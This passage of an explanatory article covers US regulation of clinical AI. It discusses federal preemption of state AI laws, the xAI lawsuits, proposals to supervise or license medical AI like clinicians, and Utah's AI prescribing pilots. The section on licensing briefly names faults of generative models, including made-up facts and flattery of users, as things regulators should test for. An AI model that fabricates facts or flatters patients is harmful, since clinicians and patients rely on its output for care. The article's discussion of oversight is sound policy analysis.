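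Even if the laws survive the order, they may not achieve much. States cannot regulate self-funded employer plans, the problem Shachar had worked on since *Gobeille*. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the bills he had seen require a person to sign off on the AI's decision but do not specify how carefully that person must check it. He warned that people tend, over time, to approve whatever the computer suggests.

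Insurers would prefer one set of rules for the whole country. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some non-profit insurers, said that dealing with a patchwork of laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, a larger trade group, also wants a national approach. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has worked on AI regulation, replied that the only alternative to state rules at the moment is no rules.

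Larry Bucshon, a heart surgeon and former Republican congressman, has made a more detailed case for preemption with co-authors in *Health Affairs Scholar*. His firm, Holland & Knight, summarises it in *The History of State Preemption and Medical Device Regulation* (2026). Before 1976, states had begun to regulate medical devices, partly with consumer protection rules that did not suit clinical products. Congress then gave the FDA authority over devices and preempted state efforts to regulate them. Bucshon and his co-authors see the same problem with AI and want a similar preemption clause for health care AI, as part of consistent federal oversight. States would keep control of some aspects of medical practice.

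This is a good argument for Congress to act, but it gives little support to the executive order. In 1976 Congress displaced state rules and set up federal review of devices in the same law. The order would remove state rules first and leave federal rules for later. If Congress modeled AI law on device law, a developer would get the most protection from state law only after the fullest federal review.

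### The order in the courts and in Congress

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. It first went to court against a state AI law in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over a Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring. The law had not yet taken effect when the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side.

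It argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the law made companies prevent unintended differences between groups but allowed discrimination meant to promote diversity. It did not argue that federal law preempted Colorado's. An equal protection argument needs no act of Congress, so Shachar's objection to the order would not protect a state against one.

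The court suspended enforcement after both sides asked for more time, and on 14 May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. The new law focuses on transparency and consumers' rights when automated tools influence important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The privacy group EPIC noted that the change may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

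xAI also sued Minnesota, over a ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people. The Justice Department filed in support of the challenge in August, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. He left the free speech question open and found that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The company had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) adds.

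Neither case tests Shachar's prediction, because in both, a company is challenging a state's law rather than the order. The most likely challenger to the order is a state that loses federal money. Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over the funding conditions before Trump signed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026). But by June the White House had given no sign that it was withholding any money, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). State legislators had also introduced more AI bills than in the year before.

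The order may still have had an effect without reaching a court. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, argue that the number of bills is a poor measure of its effect, because the threat of lawsuits and lost funding can weaken or stop the more ambitious ones. In Utah, a bill on safety and transparency for AI developers won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. Their other main example is an Arizona proposal on AI-generated media that they had worked on, and they acknowledge that the order may be only part of the reason it stalled. The order's effect in Colorado is also unclear, because the governor had already supported a moratorium on state AI laws. The court win that Shachar expects would not bring back bills that legislators have already dropped.

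The administration has asked Congress for the power she says the president lacks. In March 2026 it published a framework for national legislation that would preempt some state AI laws but leave states their traditional role in areas such as fraud and child safety. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and key members of both parties criticised it harshly. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models.

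## Treating clinical AI as a supervised or licensed practitioner

Shachar has co-written two proposals for regulating medical AI, both of which borrow from the way states regulate clinicians. The first, from 2022, covers autonomous AI, which diagnoses or treats patients without a clinician's input. It would apply the kinds of oversight that states use for nurse practitioners. The second, from 2025, would require generative AI models to earn a licence.

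### Supervising AI like a nurse practitioner

Shachar wrote the 2022 article with Walker Morrell, a bioethics graduate about to start at Harvard Law School, and Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At the time, the FDA was planning to regulate medical AI as "software as a medical device". It wanted to use health records, bills and user feedback to monitor each product after sale.

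Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, gave four reasons why this may not be enough. Patients in ordinary clinics vary more than those in a trial, so it is hard to tell from their records whether the product worked. The FDA estimates that it receives reports of only 0.5 percent of medical device incidents. Patients use autonomous products themselves, and they usually cannot judge whether a diagnosis was right. The data arrive only after patients have received care, too late to prevent the first injuries.

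A doctor who is present could notice problems sooner and stop some of them. The authors therefore wanted to keep device review but also treat autonomous AI as a physician extender, meaning a clinician, such as a nurse practitioner, who treats patients with some independence.

States regulate nurse practitioners in roughly three ways. Some let them diagnose, treat and prescribe without a doctor's oversight. Others require a written agreement with a doctor, who works with them on nearly equal terms. The strictest states require a doctor's supervision. The paper adapts these into three levels of oversight for AI, and the FDA would choose the level when it reviewed a product.

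The FDA could start from the risk categories set by an international forum of device regulators. An AI system that diagnoses or treats patients falls into Category II, III or IV, depending on how serious the condition is.

| Oversight level | State model | Minimum level for | Doctor's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Massachusetts | Category II (non-serious conditions) | None |
| Collaborative | Arkansas | Category III (serious conditions) | Reviews as much as the protocol requires |
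| Supervisory | Florida | Category IV (critical conditions) | Reviews every decision before it takes effect |

The FDA could ask for more oversight than the minimum if the evidence for a product was weak or its training data did not represent the intended patients. The authors did not explain how the agency should weigh these factors against one another.

At the collaborative and supervisory levels, the AI could operate only under a written protocol with one or more doctors. These doctors would have to work at the practice that uses the product, specialise in the relevant field and be trained to oversee the AI. The protocol would have to state how they will check the AI's work and which of its functions are switched on. The doctors would have to keep the protocol on site and show it to a regulator on request. States and hospitals could add requirements but could not lower the level set by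 the FDA.

One example in the paper is a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a collaborative protocol, the doctor might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. Under a supervisory protocol, the doctor would have to review every diagnosis and prescription first. If the AI wrongly prescribed antibiotics to an adult, a supervising doctor would have a chance to stop it. A doctor who checked every tenth prescription would probably never see the mistake, but would have far more time for other patients.

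If patients complained, or the AI went beyond its protocol, a regulator could revoke the protocol. It could also bar the doctor from overseeing such products. The authors thought state medical boards might be best placed to do this, since the review would mainly concern the doctor's conduct, but were not sure the boards would want the job or could do it. Another option was for the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid to pay only for AI used under a proper protocol. A doctor who broke that condition might be liable for defrauding the government.

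Some algorithms keep learning from new data after they go on sale. The FDA would review such a product again, and could move it to another level, if a change both went beyond what the manufacturer had declared in advance and gave the product a new intended use. The second condition leaves a gap, because if an update made the ear infection product less accurate at the same job, the FDA would have no reason under this rule to review it again, and the doctor would have to notice the problem.

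The authors expect independent AI to bring benefits like those of independent nurse practitioners. They cite a systematic review that found full independence for nurse practitioners improves access to care, particularly in rural and underserved areas, without lowering its quality. But the review studied trained nurses, and software may not perform as well. The authors add that a nurse practitioner can treat only one patient at a time, while the same software can treat many people in many places. For the same reason, one software fault could harm many people before anyone noticed.

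The framework also assumes that doctors can oversee AI well. W. Nicholson Price II, who co-edited the 2022 book on medical devices with Shachar, argues that most clinicians lack both the time and the expertise to do so. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his case. One algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital rather than signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray at a time is unlikely to spot this flaw. Clinicians also tend to trust automated recommendations, and often miss a model's errors even when they have tools meant to reveal them.

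Price wants regulators to test AI as an independent tool that must work with little help from clinicians, and experts to audit random samples of its work afterward. His objection is strongest against the supervisory level, where patients with critical conditions depend on a busy doctor checking every decision carefully. Reviewing every tenth prescription is closer to the audits he recommends.

### A licence for generative AI

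By 2025 many clinicians were using large language models, which can do far more than diagnose ear infections. That November, Shachar published a second proposal with Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, Ariel Stern of the University of Potsdam and Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University.

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that generative models do not fit this system. Device review works best for a product that stays the same, has a narrow purpose and comes from one manufacturer. Dattani (2025) explains in *From Software to Practitioner* that developers update generative models frequently, and that a single model might interpret a scan, work out a dose and counsel the patient. One company may also build a model that others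 adapt or extend, which makes it unclear who is accountable for the result.

Many of these tools avoid device review. A 2016 federal law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and developers put nearly all AI platforms in that category, according to Medscape's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026).

Under the proposal, a developer would apply for a licence for its base model. The model would first have to pass tests in each competency it needs, the equivalent of a doctor's board examinations. It would then go through a supervised pilot at an accredited health system, which the authors compare to a residency. The licence would set the model's scope of practice, as state law does for clinicians.

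A hospital would still decide whether to use a licensed model. Hospitals already decide which procedures each doctor may perform, a process called credentialing. Similarly, a hospital's AI committee could allow some of a model's licensed functions and refuse others. It would track the results and could switch the model off if they were too poor.

The developer would have to repeat updated tests every year and report how the model performed with patients. A disciplinary board would handle complaints. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the board could put a model on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models.

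The proposed regulator also changed. Under the 2022 proposal, the FDA would decide how much oversight each product needed. In 2025 the first choice was a new federal digital licensing board. As a fallback, the FDA could test models before release, so that developers would not have to apply to fifty states. State medical boards could then handle oversight and discipline under common standards.

In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye called the proposal "a clever thought experiment". They liked its flexibility but questioned who would have the expertise to run it. Medical boards know how to license people, but it is not clear that anyone could build similar expertise in AI. They also expected that some central regulation would still be needed to assess a model's dangers before its release.

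A federal board would partly answer this objection, because one national body could hire specialists whom fifty state boards would struggle to find. The fallback is weaker because it gives discipline to the state boards, whose capacity Shachar and her co-authors had doubted in 2022.

### Who is liable

In 2022 the authors called the effect on malpractice liability "unclear", partly because courts had decided few cases about medical AI. They thought a patient harmed by an independent product might sue its developer and the hospital. A doctor overseeing the product might also be liable, as doctors sometimes are when they fail to supervise a nurse practitioner properly.

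Under the 2025 proposal, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable when a model has a restricted licence or performs a higher-risk function. Liability moves to the developer as the model gains autonomy in lower-risk functions. Suppose a model prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who is allergic to it. The patient would have a claim against the doctor and the hospital if a doctor had to approve the prescription, but against the developer if the licence allowed the model to prescribe alone.

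The authors expect clear rules to help insurers offer cover for AI. They also published a 2026 article on incentives for digital health products.

Rittenberg and colleagues still call responsibility for the AI's decisions a "thorny question". If Price is right, doctors would be liable for errors in the riskiest decisions even though they are poorly placed to catch those errors. Hospitals might then give doctors more time for checking, or avoid the technology. The rule would also need legislation, because a licensing board could not rewrite state liability law. If the FDA approved the models as devices, some developers might argue that federal law preempts claims against them, as makers of the highest-risk devices often can.

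### Whether a changing model can hold a licence

Unlike a doctor who has passed an examination, a model can change overnight when its developer updates it, and the update may alter its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

The tests are another difficulty. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told Medscape that AI does not think like a person, so regulators should not simply adapt examinations written for people. He described a "fragile frontier", where a model does extremely well on one test and fails badly on another. Bressman seems to agree, writing in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark". He wants regulators to test generative models before release for their particular faults, including made-up facts, flattery of the user and erratic performance.

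Yearly retesting would catch a gradual decline, but a developer might release several updates between tests. Reports on clinical performance could reveal a bad update, though only after it had affected patients. A licence would be more reliable if it covered a specific version of the model and stated which changes require a new test. The 2022 article included a narrow rule of this kind for learning algorithms. A hospital can also change how a licensed model behaves by connecting it to other software, and the hospital's AI committee would have to catch any resulting problems.

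Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a rival framework, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, in JAMA in spring 2026. They endorse licensing but tie the licence more closely to where the AI works. Bergman told Penn LDI that the clinical risk lies in how people deploy a model, and he illustrated the plan with a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors.

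The model would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the centre while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for that setting, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The licence would last one or two years.

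The examination requirement is hard to reconcile with Bressman's view that such exams no longer mean much. The supervised period is the better part of the plan because it tests the model on the centre's own patients.

Bergman and his co-authors also put more weight on autonomy. Bergman argues that the number of doctors limits how much AI can do if it only assists them. To make up a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, some AI would have to work with little or no supervision. The health centre would carry "real responsibility" for it, whereas the 2025 proposal would move liability to the developer as the AI's autonomy grows.

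The three want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by fees from developers. Its certificates would bind the states, which could still regulate scope of practice and supervision. Bergman, like Shachar, maintains that an executive order could not preempt state law in this way.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah already lets AI systems prescribe on a small scale, through temporary waivers of state rules. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree to these waivers together with the agency that regulates the profession. Each agreement covers one company and a defined set of tasks. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession".

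The first prescribing pilot was with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon after the AI issues it, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample.

After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit. The office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits.

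On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to STAT News (2026), the board said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The 2022 article had suggested that state medical boards might revoke an AI system's protocol, but Utah's board could only object to the pilot.

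The state later involved the board more, and a working group of the board now gives feedback on new proposals. The office also made it harder for Doctronic to reach the second phase. The AI must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, instead of 250 in total.

Bressman called the pilot a "flawed regulatory playbook" in April. He objected that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance later. The office says that companies may propose benchmarks but that it and the licensing agency must approve them, with advice from outside clinicians. That answers part of his criticism, but another state could approve quite different benchmarks, so there would still be no common standard for when an AI is ready to practise.

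In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. The pilot has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

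The state's description of such pilots is stricter in places. Two doctors must approve each prescription at first. The AI can move past this stage only if doctors agree with at least 95 percent of its decisions and it never misses a case it should have stopped. Nolla's AI can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments, and must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

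Utah's first stage resembles the supervisory level in the 2022 article, and the later ones resemble the collaborative level. But under the 2022 plan the FDA would set the level of oversight, while in Utah the state and the company agree on it. The company must carry insurance or cover claims itself, and patients keep their right to sue. Utah also keeps a doctor's name on every prescription, even when no doctor has looked at it, whereas under the 2025 proposal the developer would take over liability at that point.

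Federal law may still be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, Shachar's frequent co-author and now a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began, and whether an AI may prescribe at all. Utah's office maintains that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

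ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would bypass the FDA by treating autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". States would then license the AI themselves. Shachar's purpose for licensing is very different, since the 2022 article relies on FDA review and the 2025 proposal calls for national standards.

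The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in Congress, would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025. The latest action on record is its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Modern Action.
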